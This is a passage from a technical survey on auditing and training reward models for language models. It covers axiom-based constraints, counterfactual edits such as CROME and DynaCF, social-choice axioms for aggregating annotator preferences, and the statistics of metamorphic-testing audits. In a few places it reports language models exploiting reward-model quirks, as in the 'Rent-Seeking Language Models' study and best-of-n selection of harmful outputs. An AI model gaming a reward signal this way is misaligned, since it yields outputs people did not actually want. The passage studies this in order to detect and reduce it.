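The 61.0% rate for axiom 3 is only weak evidence against the rule that true answers should beat false ones. In the other 39% of comparisons, people preferred an answer full of invented claims to the best answer on the forum, but ChatGPT had written those claims to be believable, and annotators who don't look up each claim will miss many of them. A low rate can therefore mean either that the constraint is doubtful or that the annotators could not see the fault, and a fixed 70% cutoff does not distinguish between them.

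The main test used 500 hard questions, such as "when do cover crops reduce nitrate leaching?", with answers from several language models. At least three annotators judged each pair of answers. The reward model trained on upvotes alone agreed with the annotators 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding axioms 1 and 2 raised agreement to 56.5%, and adding all six raised it to 66.8%. This model had only 220 million parameters, while GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, reached 65.4%. GPT-4 also rated 8.9% of pairs as ties. If those ties counted as misses, breaking them at random would have put GPT-4 ahead, at about 70%. The comparison with GPT-4 is now mostly of historical interest, but the rise from 38.3% to 66.8% within one small model shows how much the choice of training pairs can matter.

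### When one constraint breaks another

Rosset and colleagues added the axioms one at a time and tested each resulting model on held-out pairs. "With evidence" marks the tests in which the model also received the retrieved passages as input. Each figure is the satisfaction rate for the 220M-parameter model.

| Axioms in training | Open-book beats closed-book | The same, with evidence | Relevant passages beat irrelevant, with evidence | Combination beats most upvoted answer |
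|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 19.4% | 25.7% |
| 0–1 | 77.7% | 53.9% | 20.2% | 47.0% |
| 0–2 | 76.4% | 69.5% | 54.5% | 66.3% |
| 0–3 | 71.3% | 22.8% | 87.7% | 58.2% |
| 0–4 | 55.1% | 73.7% | 98.4% | 59.7% |
| 0–5 | 53.4% | 79.0% | 98.1% | 97.4% |

Adding the truthfulness pairs (axiom 3) cut the rate for open-book answers with evidence from 69.5% to 22.8%. The same pairs raised the rate for relevant passages from 54.5% to 87.7%, so a developer who checked only that constraint would have called the change a success. Adding the irrelevant-grounding pairs (axiom 4) then raised the rate for open-book answers with evidence to 73.7%, but the rate without evidence fell from 71.3% to 55.1%.

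The way the truthfulness pairs were built may explain the collapse. In some of them, a closed-book answer must score higher than a falsified open-book answer. The falsified answer still resembles the retrieved passages, so a model that sees those passages can lower its loss by penalizing any answer that resembles them, including true open-book answers. The irrelevant-grounding pairs instead train the model to prefer answers that match the relevant passages, which would explain the recovery.

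Dilution is a weaker explanation. Every model trained for the same 16,000 steps, so adding a new type of pair meant training less on the others. But training on fewer groundedness pairs should have moved the rate back towards 53.9%, the rate for the model trained on none, and it fell far below that.

A perfect scorer would not reach 100% in the open-book columns either, because people preferred the open-book answer only 57.4% of the time on the questions they judged. The final 79.0% is therefore not clearly better than 69.5%, though 22.8% is hard to defend under any interpretation.

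TFC2 and the first version of TDC contradict each other algebraically, whatever the data. These axioms are compatible, since a scorer can prefer true answers to false ones and also prefer answers with good sources. The conflict arose because the training pairs let the model satisfy one constraint through a feature that another constraint depends on. Neither comparing the axioms on paper nor testing each one only after training on it would have revealed this. The developer has to rerun every test after each addition, in every input format the model will receive.

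Even the full table only partly establishes the cause. The five axioms can be added to the upvotes in 32 combinations, and the table covers the six that come from adding them one at a time in a single order. Axiom 4 may have repaired the damage from axiom 3, or it might have worked just as well without axiom 3.

### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method in which a language model chooses the constraints for each prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash first names five attributes that matter for answering the prompt. It then rewrites the better response to worsen one attribute, or the worse response to improve one, with instructions to change nothing else. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original.

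In one example, the prompt asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To lower accuracy, Gemini changed the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat to a claim that they make the sky brighter. To lower format, it removed the table. Developers usually want a reward model to ignore format as a superficial feature, but it matters here because the user asked for a table. Choosing attributes separately for each prompt avoids a fixed rule that would be wrong in such cases.

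CROME never edits superficial features on purpose. To teach the model to ignore them, it takes two responses to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If a bulleted and a plain explanation of photosynthesis both appear under a question about tax deadlines, the bullets should earn nothing. With Δ as the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

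which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 for a gap of three points. The constraint behind it is only roughly true. An irrelevant response that insults the user is worse than an irrelevant response that doesn't.

The table gives accuracy for models that compare two responses directly, all built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made from responses to other questions. The first column uses held-out pairs from the training source.

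| Training | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| CROME, with edits by Gemma-3-27B | – | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Held-out accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on the transformed inputs of reWordBench rose by almost 13 points. Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild that benchmark from its description. In their tests, CROME beat the other two models on 21 of the 23 transformations. Some of this advantage comes from CROME's higher accuracy on the original pairs. CROME lost 19.8% of its accuracy between the original and transformed text, which is the measure Wu and colleagues use, and RRM lost 21.5%. The gains also depend on which model writes the edits. When the weaker Gemma model wrote them, accuracy on reWordBench was nearly five points lower.

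Both kinds of pair seem necessary. Every version trained with tie pairs did better than one trained only on the attribute edits. Ties between responses to an unrelated question gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from ties in which a language model rewrites the worse response to match the better one in substance but not in style.

In best-of-n sampling on harmful prompts, 32.2% of the outputs CROME selected from two drafts were harmful, compared with 32.8% for the standard model. With 32 drafts, the shares rose to 39.4% for CROME and 42.1% for the standard model. CROME's training therefore slowed the rise in harmful outputs as the number of drafts grew, but did not prevent it.

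### Faulty pairs and doubtful constraints

Rewrites often change more than the developer intended. In the global warming example, the edit meant to lower clarity deleted the sentence about trapped heat and the example of cleared forests. Gemini's list of what makes that answer complete includes mechanisms and examples, so the edit also lowered completeness, but the automatic check still passed it.

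CROME then keeps only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) goes further and adds only rewritten responses that the current model ranks wrongly. This saves computing time but raises the share of pairs with wrong labels. Suppose that 5 of 100 generated pairs have the wrong label, and that the current model judges 80% of all pairs correctly. Its ranking will differ from the label on 19 of the 95 good pairs and on 4 of the 5 bad ones. The filter keeps these 23 pairs, and about one in six of them has the wrong label.

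An edit that correctly adds the intended feature can still teach a reward model a false constraint. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against the five features they had tested. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Before this training, the model already preferred lists about as much as people do, so pairs in which the list always loses could only move it away from human preferences. Its RewardBench score hardly changed, so overall accuracy didn't reveal that the model had improved on some features and worsened on others.

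### Work from 2026

One way to limit such damage is to use the edited texts only for measurement. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, strip superficial features from the chosen response by fixed rules, for instance by removing headings or filler phrases. During training, they check how far its lead over the rejected response changes. Each original pair then gets the weight

max(0.1, 1 − s)

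where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the preference flips. If the chosen response leads by 2.0 points with its headings and by 1.6 without them, s is 0.4 and the pair counts for 0.6 of its normal weight. The model thus learns less from pairs that it currently judges by their looks. A weakness of the formula is that a model that spreads its scores more widely will push more pairs down to the minimum.

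On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the richer style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed about the same. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training.

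*DynaCF* also tests training on the edited pairs in addition to the weighting. The average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when the edited pairs counted for more. These differences are small, and every version still beat ordinary training, which averaged 71.9%. CROME's success with edited pairs need not contradict this, because its edits create new faults for the model to detect, whereas the *DynaCF* edits only remove decoration from a response that was already preferred.

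Two other methods change the reward model itself and use constraints mainly to test the result. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should determine the score from those that should not. Adding a flattering phrase to the start of some responses lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 points on unfamiliar data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a term to the training loss and tests the model on pairs of rewrites. The trained models' scores did not depend on length but depended more on whether a response stayed on topic.

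### Learning how the pairs were made

A model trained on a constraint's test cases may learn to recognize how the developer made them instead of learning the constraint. In the truthfulness pairs, the loser has always gone through a rewrite that splits it into claims and joins them again. If this leaves traces in the wording, the model can use them to pick the winner without detecting the false claims. In the thoroughness pairs, ChatGPT wrote every winner and forum users wrote the losers, so the model could pick the winner by preferring ChatGPT's style. A similar doubt applies to Rennings and colleagues' rankers, which handled copied passages better after training on copied passages.

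The thoroughness results support this suspicion. After training on such pairs, the 220M-parameter model scored the combination above the most upvoted answer in 97.4% of cases and a 7B-parameter version did so in 99.0%, while people preferred the combination in 80.3%. This gap could be harmless if the combination was always slightly better and annotators disagreed at random. But when Rosset and colleagues trained the larger model with margins based on GPT-4's scores for each answer, its rate fell to 59.0%. They conclude that even large models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers.

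The ranking test has the same problem, because its lists mix real answers with answers to related questions, just as the training pairs do. Adding the relevance pairs raised MRR on Stack Exchange from 0.312 to 0.643. A set of 17,622 human comparisons between answers from WebGPT, a language model that searches the web, was not built this way. On that set, the relevance pairs raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 55.7%, and all six axioms together reached 58.1%, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the longer answer.

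Other results are hard to explain by construction alone. The 2019 rankers trained on passages with words inserted or deleted, yet they improved on unedited passages. CROME improved on typing errors, ciphers and misleading code comments without training on any of them. Language models wrote all the answers to the 500 hard questions, so a general bias toward machine-written text could not have helped, but a bias toward the style of stronger models could have, because many of the pairs contained one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model.

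*World Models in Words* (2026) measured the difference. Its researchers trained a model that reads both images and text to prefer valid accounts of physical changes over accounts with constructed errors. The model chose correctly in 79% of cases when the errors were constructed in ways it had not seen in training, and in 71% of cases when the errors were mistakes the base model had made on its own. Both figures are well above chance, so the model had learned more than how to recognize signs of construction, but testing it only on constructed errors would have overstated how much more.

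Once a developer has trained on a constraint, new cases from the same generator are therefore poor evidence that the model satisfies it. Natural errors and cases built by another method are better tests. A developer can also make sure both texts carry the same traces of rewriting, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did by comparing two rewrites. For truthfulness, this would mean having ChatGPT split a correct answer into claims and rejoin them unchanged. A model that had learned only to recognize the rewriting could not then tell the true version from the false one.

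## Constraints on how a reward model combines people's preferences

Annotators disagree about many pairs of responses, so training a reward model on their choices also determines whose preferences count. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, work on the same problem and use their own form of constraint analysis to prove which voting rules meet a given condition. For reward models, the proofs are about the rule that turns people's choices into scores.

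### The loss function as a voting rule

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) begins with an idealised Bradley–Terry model that can give each response to a prompt any score. If the training data cover every pair of responses, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, which is the share of annotators who prefer a response to another one, averaged over the other responses. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. The scores produce this ranking because the loss is lowest when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

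*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets all five votes against green and two against blue, for an average of 70%. Blue gets three votes against each of the others, for an average of 60%, and green averages 20%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores red highest, although three of the five people rank blue first.

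Whether this is a fault depends on what one requires of the rule. Write w(a ≻ b) for the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, use two constraints, which they call axioms:

- **Pareto optimality (PO).** If w(a ≻ b) = 1, then a must rank above b. When everyone prefers a, it must score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency (PMC).** A ranking is the majority ranking if, for every pair, it places a above b exactly when w(a ≻ b) > 1/2. If a majority ranking exists and some reward function of the permitted kind can produce it, the fitted reward must produce it.

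The majority ranking of the colours is blue, red, green, so the idealised Bradley–Terry model violates PMC. The model always satisfies PO if each annotator's choices form a consistent ranking. When everyone prefers a to b, anyone who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to that response, so a must have the higher average.

### How a linear reward can overrule a unanimous vote

A usable reward model must score responses that nobody has judged, so it can't set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues study the simplest such model. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector x, and its score is the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩. Training chooses only the weights θ, which resembles training only the last layer of a language model.

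Training minimises the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

where n(a ≻ b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. The Bradley–Terry model uses ℓ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The theorem assumes that ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere, and that it is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Any rule that minimises such a loss over linear rewards then fails both PO and PMC. The assumptions cover the Bradley–Terry loss and also the hinge loss, which stops penalising a pair once the lead reaches a set margin. To fail, here, means that at least one set of responses and annotators exists on which the rule breaks the constraint, even though every annotator has ranked every response.

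Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler example of the mechanism, with a single annotator and learned weights that must form a vector of length 1. The annotator ranks the responses a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ) by the weights (ε, 1). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the annotator's values for a, b and c are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a, c, b. The learned weights with the lowest loss are about (0.998, 0.055). They give a, b and c scores of 0.998, 0 and −0.094, which wrongly places b above c.

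| Comparison | Loss at the best weights | Loss at the annotator's own weights, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| a over c | 0.289 | 0.512 |
| c over b | 0.741 | 0.671 |
| Total | 1.344 | 1.677 |

Ranking c and b correctly would reduce the loss on that pair by 0.07 but increase it on the other two by 0.40. Because a is far from both b and c, comparisons involving a affect the loss more. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a budget that training spends where it reduces the loss most.

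Ordinary training has no such limit, so a reward model could easily fit a single annotator's ranking. But disagreement between annotators has a similar effect to a limit. When they split on a pair of responses, a large gap between the two scores produces a high loss whichever response scores higher, so training keeps the gap small.

This invented example follows the pattern of Hollender and Kraiczy's proof. Three annotators rank four responses with two features, helpfulness and harmlessness. Two annotators care only about helpfulness and rank the responses F, E, D⁺, D. The third cares only about harmlessness and ranks them D⁺, D, E, F.

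| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | −5.9 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D⁺ | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

D⁺ is better than D on both qualities and all three annotators prefer it, but it scores lower. The fitted weights are −0.49 for helpfulness and −0.55 for harmlessness, so the model penalises both qualities. The annotators split two to one on each of the other five pairs, so the model fits each pair best when the majority's choice leads by about 0.7 points. No weights produce that lead on all five pairs, and the best compromise makes both weights negative. With only two weights, the model can't correct D⁺'s score without fitting the disputed pairs worse. The result also violates PMC, because ranking by helpfulness alone would reproduce the majority ranking.

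D and D⁺ are almost the same response, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the two responses in Ge and colleagues' proof as differing only by "a vanishing perturbation". The violation still matters because the weights also apply to responses outside the training data. A new response with 5 on both features, far better than D by everyone's standards, would score about −5.2. Reinforcement learning with this reward would push the language model away from such responses.

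In their proof, Ge and colleagues mistakenly assign one group of annotators the weights (1, 1), which do not produce the unanimous preference the proof needs. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that changing the weights fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds.

### A rule that satisfies both

Ge and colleagues first tried a loss that penalises only disagreements with the majority on each pair, regardless of the majority's size. The resulting rule satisfies PMC for any nondecreasing ℓ that takes some value below ℓ(0). But it fails PO, as does every linear rule that depends only on the majority's choice on each pair.

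The proof uses a response that beats every other by majority vote but has features that prevent any linear reward from ranking it first. The rule must therefore rank some other response above it. For each response the rule could rank above it, Ge and colleagues construct a set of votes with the same majorities in which everyone prefers the majority favourite to that response. The rule produces the same ranking for all these sets of votes because their majorities are the same, so it violates PO on one of them.

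Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), therefore also uses the unanimous votes. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. LCPO builds a ranking from the top:

1. Turn each unanimous preference into a condition on the weights, ⟨θ, x(a)⟩ > ⟨θ, x(b)⟩.
2. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check, with a linear program, whether any weights rank it first and meet all the conditions. If none do, try the response with the next highest score.
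3. Fix the first place and fill the second in the same way, then continue to the end.

The result satisfies PO and PMC. It also puts a response first if a majority of annotators rank it first, and a response in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up their ranking. These guarantees rely on the strong assumption that every annotator's ranking could itself come from a linear reward. Any annotator's weights then meet all the conditions in step 1, so at least one solution exists. Without that assumption, there may be no response that LCPO can put first.

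Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and did not try to outperform existing training methods. LCPO requires information about which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair, though not complete rankings from everyone. For thousands of responses to different prompts, a developer would have to estimate both from a few votes per pair.

### More flexible rewards and better data

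Hollender and Kraiczy show that the rule still fails PO and PMC when the reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, rather than only linear. The annotators' preferences remain linear, and the failures occur even with two features and three annotators. The result assumes that ℓ is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with ℓ′(0) > 0, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

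For any fixed degree d, the proof constructs d(d + 1) + 2 responses on which the best polynomial of that degree violates PO. That is 4 responses for d = 1 and 112 for d = 10. The disputed comparisons among them determine every coefficient of the best polynomial, which leaves no freedom to rank the unanimous pair correctly. But for any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each one its ideal score, and PO would hold on that set. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a more flexible model fails as often as a linear one.

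Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the weights have a suitable finite bound, but they show only that PO fails. They conjecture that PO also fails for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture of current language models. All these proofs assume fixed features, whereas developers often train a reward model's internal features along with its final layer.

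Changing the data works better. An annotator with linear preferences chooses between a and b based only on the direction of the difference vector x(a) − x(b). The vector's length affects only how strongly the pair influences training. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider data in which the difference vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. Suppose that ℓ is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with ℓ′(0) > 0, and that at least two annotators' preferences point in different directions. Then the best linear reward satisfies PO on every possible comparison, including those absent from the data.

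With such symmetrical data and the length of θ held fixed, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between θ and the annotator's own weights. If θ misranked a pair on which all annotators agreed, rotating it could bring it closer to every annotator's weights at once, which would lower every annotator's contribution to the loss. So a θ that violates PO can't minimize the loss.

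Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PO can fail when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. A developer can easily fix the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. In the example with D and D⁺, this alone puts D⁺ above D. Covering directions evenly is harder, because it may require reweighting the pairs or collecting new ones, and the theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons are enough. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the data will never come close to covering every direction.

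PMC can fail even with these ideal data.

### When linear rewards can satisfy the constraints

Nasipuri and colleagues' October paper takes the features and votes as given and determines whether any linear reward could satisfy the constraints. Suppose three responses have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them in ascending or descending order, so it cannot produce the other four possible rankings. If everyone ranks the responses 1, 2, 0 from best to worst, no training method can satisfy PO without better features.

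Their general test takes each pair that the reward must rank correctly and subtracts the worse response's feature vector from the better one's. A suitable linear reward exists exactly when no weighted sum of these differences is zero, where the weights are nonnegative and not all zero. In the example, the differences are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Twice the first plus the second is zero, so no linear reward works. If the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features, and the feature vectors are in general position (no accidental alignments), a linear reward can always satisfy the majority preferences that remain after enough are removed to break any cycles.

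When no linear reward works, Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's score and minimise the total size of the corrections. The corrected scores satisfy PO and PMC on every dataset. But each correction applies only to its own response, so only the linear part can score new text. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it ranks wrongly or by too small a margin.

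The method was tested on data in which five people each ranked four machine-written statements on a topic of public debate. Each trial used 500 topics. The features were 768 numbers from a standard text-embedding model.

| Method (linear part only) | Unanimous preferences violated | Other majority preferences violated |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
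| Smallest corrections, with a penalty for wrong pairs | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The Bradley–Terry reward violates PO on real votes, though rarely, and most of those violations could have been avoided using the same features. However, these rates were measured on the same preferences used to fit the methods, and the correction methods are designed to reduce these violations. They could have done so by fitting quirks of the 500 topics, so only a test on new topics would show whether their advantage holds.

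### Should the majority always win?

The colour example is a good argument for PMC. Without green, the Bradley–Terry model would rank blue above red, by three votes to two. Adding green puts red ahead of blue, even though everyone ranks green below red. The choice between two responses thus depends on which other responses the developer happened to include. According to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies of a response can shift Bradley–Terry scores in a similar way, which should worry developers who add many edited copies to their training data.

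But red is also a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability. For a language model that serves everyone, that may be a better goal than matching the taste of a narrow majority. Hollender and Kraiczy raise a related doubt about PMC. With two groups of annotators and data in all directions, PMC requires the reward to follow one group completely if it makes up 51% of annotators, and the other completely if that share falls to 49%. Many developers would prefer to give some weight to both groups.

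*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that Borda-like training will leave majorities dissatisfied and lose rare but important preferences. PMC helps with the first problem but could make the treatment of minorities worse. For example, if 90% of users find a warning about drug interactions tedious and the other 10% need it, the majority would vote to delete it.

When majority preferences contain a cycle, no majority ranking exists, so PMC places no requirement on any pair of responses, including pairs outside the cycle. For example, suppose one annotator ranks three responses a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that no reward model can represent such a cycle. Nasipuri and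 colleagues keep requirements on the remaining pairs by dropping only enough majority preferences to break each cycle, and an auditor could do the same.

How a reward model combines preferences should depend on why annotators disagree. If a question has a right answer, and annotators make independent mistakes but are each right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than a single annotator. If they differ in taste or values, a 51% majority is a poor reason to ignore everyone else. Developers can discard the minority's votes without noticing. Halpern and colleagues point out that many well-known systems replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. With free scores, this changes the ranking from Borda to Copeland, and blue wins.

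Pareto optimality (PO) is much harder to reject, because a violation goes against everyone's stated preference. But the annotators can all be wrong, for instance when a false claim sounds convincing and none of them checks it.

### From the training rule to a trained model

PO and PMC apply to a training rule across all the data it might receive. Ge and colleagues' theorem proves that there are datasets on which linear Bradley–Terry training violates these constraints, but it doesn't show how common such datasets are or whether a particular reward model was trained on one. A diagnostic dataset tests only one trained model, so even a perfect result doesn't guarantee that the same training would work on different data.

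A practical audit could start by having several people judge the same pairs of responses and keeping the pairs on which they all agree. Unanimity is the precondition, and the model's satisfaction rate is the share of these pairs on which it scores the preferred response higher. Next, the auditor would fit a second reward model to the same features and training votes, using a method that directly penalises violations, and compare the two models on held-out pairs. If the second model does much better, the training rule is probably at fault. If both fail on the same pairs, the features may not contain what people care about. Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment already has most of these parts, but not the held-out pairs.

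The auditor would need many votes per pair to establish that users agree. If 80% of all users prefer one response, five random annotators will all prefer it about 33% of the time. Even when users are evenly split, five annotators will all agree about 6% of the time. With so few votes, some apparent PO violations would involve pairs on which users disagree.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The majority is then one person's choice, so passing this test doesn't show how training handles disagreement. To test how training combines preferences, a developer could simulate annotators with known preferences, run the normal training on their votes and check whether the model reverses any preference they all share.

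Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles as the voters. Some developers already have a language model compare responses on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With these three criteria as voters instead of thousands of people, unanimous votes are common and easy to collect. An auditor could gather pairs in which one response is better on all three criteria and require the reward model to score it higher. Those pairs would form a diagnostic dataset for PO, although the labels would be only as reliable as the model that judged each criterion.

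## What a violation shows, and what it does not

Suppose an audit finds that adding an empty sentence raises a reward model's score. To conclude that the model has a defect worth repairing, the auditor needs four premises:

1. A good scorer must satisfy the constraint.
2. The texts in the test case meet the constraint's precondition.
3. The violation is large enough to affect the responses that the scorer selects or trains a language model to write.
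4. Repairing it would make those responses better.

Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correct behaviour, so a violation "indicates a fault". This makes the first premise true by definition and assumes the second. Neither can be safely assumed for ordinary language. Even a real fault may be too small to matter, or hard to repair without causing another.

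### Constraints that a good scorer may break

Almost no rule about good writing holds without exception, so a violation may only mean that the score reflects something the rule leaves out. The 2004 wording of TDC conflicted with TFC2, and human relevance labels disagreed with several of the constraints that DistilBERT violated.

A newer example comes from reward models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models of one to two billion parameters against small reward models. They used the average score from two stronger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. A program deleted one habit at a time, such as headings, disclaimers or closing summaries, and left the rest of the text alone. In most pairings of language model and reward model, the stronger models valued closing summaries more than the small reward model did. A tester who took summaries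 for padding might require that deleting one not lower the score. That constraint would count any credit the small model gave summaries as a fault, even though the stronger models usually gave them more.

An auditor's constraint only has to hold for the pairs in the test, not for all writing. Adding the comment "good" to a program never changes what the program does, so no sensible purpose could justify a higher score for it. When the purpose is disputable, the auditor can ask people to judge the same pairs and drop the constraint if they disagree with it. The remaining constraints are usually narrow, and violating a narrow constraint is better evidence than violating a sweeping one.

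### Faulty test cases

The largest study of false alarms, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), tested language models rather than reward models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 relations from the literature, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

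Three of the researchers then read a sample of the violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The paper gives the sample size as 967 in its results and 937 in its introduction, and Terragni's 2026 article repeats 937.

The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed too much or too little. One program for adding spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Others came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are right. A reward model returns a number, so its auditor avoids most comparison problems, but bad edits can still cause false alarms.

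Repeating the test doesn't remove false alarms either, because a question garbled by a bad edit stays garbled in every run. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

The researchers drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, however many violations it had. A relation that failed ten times therefore counted as much in the 62% as one that failed thousands of times, so multiplying 18% by 62% to get 11% does not give a reliable estimate of how often the models were at fault across all tests. In this invented example, each of two relations has 10,000 tests. In both cases, the violation rate averages 18% and the share of violations that are real faults averages 62%.

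| | Violations of relation A | Real share | Violations of relation B | Real share | Real faults in all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 200 | 90% | 3,400 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Case 2 | 200 | 34% | 3,400 | 90% | 15.6% |

The overall rate is the average of each combination's share of real faults, weighted by its number of violations. This rate would still exclude errors that break no relation. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong, often because the model gave a similar wrong answer to the edited question.

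Audits can still be worth running when nearly four violations in ten are false alarms, because the rate varies and an auditor can lower it. Cho and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of language software with false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%. An auditor who reads a few dozen violations of each constraint can find out which edits are unreliable and drop them.

### What 48 violations in 400 pairs are worth

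In a hypothetical audit, a reward model breaks a constraint on 48 of 400 pairs, a violation rate of 12%. With only 400 pairs, this rate is uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 9.2% to 15.6%.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. Suppose that 5% of the pairs also have the wrong label, so that the response marked as better is really the worse one, and that these mistakes are independent of the model's errors. If t is the model's true error rate, the audit will record a violation at the rate

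0.95 · t + 0.05 · (1 − t) = 0.05 + 0.9 · t

Setting this equal to 0.12 gives t ≈ 7.8%. If the labelling error rate is exactly 5%, the same correction gives an interval of 4.6% to 11.7%. Of the 48 violations, about 30 are real and about 18 come from wrong labels. More than a third of the violations are therefore false even though only one pair in twenty is mislabelled, because a fairly good model also makes few errors.

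Independence is a strong assumption. In the faulty pairs, the edit may instead have changed nothing important, so that neither text is better. A model would then order these 20 pairs roughly at random and produce about ten false violations. That leaves 38 violations on 380 sound pairs, or 10%. The auditor has to read some of the pairs to know which correction applies.

The 400 pairs may also come from only 100 prompts, with four edits of each response. A model that fails on one edit of a response will often fail on the others, so the pairs provide less information than 400 independent pairs would. If results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 pairs provide about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 8% to 18%.

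Comparisons between models are more reliable. If a second reward model breaks the constraint on 32 of the same pairs, its recorded rate is 8% and its corrected rate is 3.3%. Independent label errors slightly shrink the gap between the two models, here from 4.4 points to 4, but they don't reverse it.

### Violations too small to matter

An extra 0.05 points for a heading looks harmless when a correct answer beats a wrong one by three points. What matters in training, however, is how the scores vary among the responses that the language model actually writes. For a small training step, the change in how often a feature appears is roughly

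η · Cov(feature, reward)

where η is the size of the step and the covariance runs over different responses to the same prompt. It is zero if every response has the feature or none does.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for an apology and 0.2 for a bulleted list, and nothing else in the score varies with either. If 5% of the responses to each prompt apologise and half contain a list, the score's covariance is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.024 with apologies and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 with lists. An audit would rank the apology as the worse fault, but training would at first favour lists about twice as strongly. If apologies reached half of the responses, their covariance would be 0.125, and training would favour them more strongly than lists.

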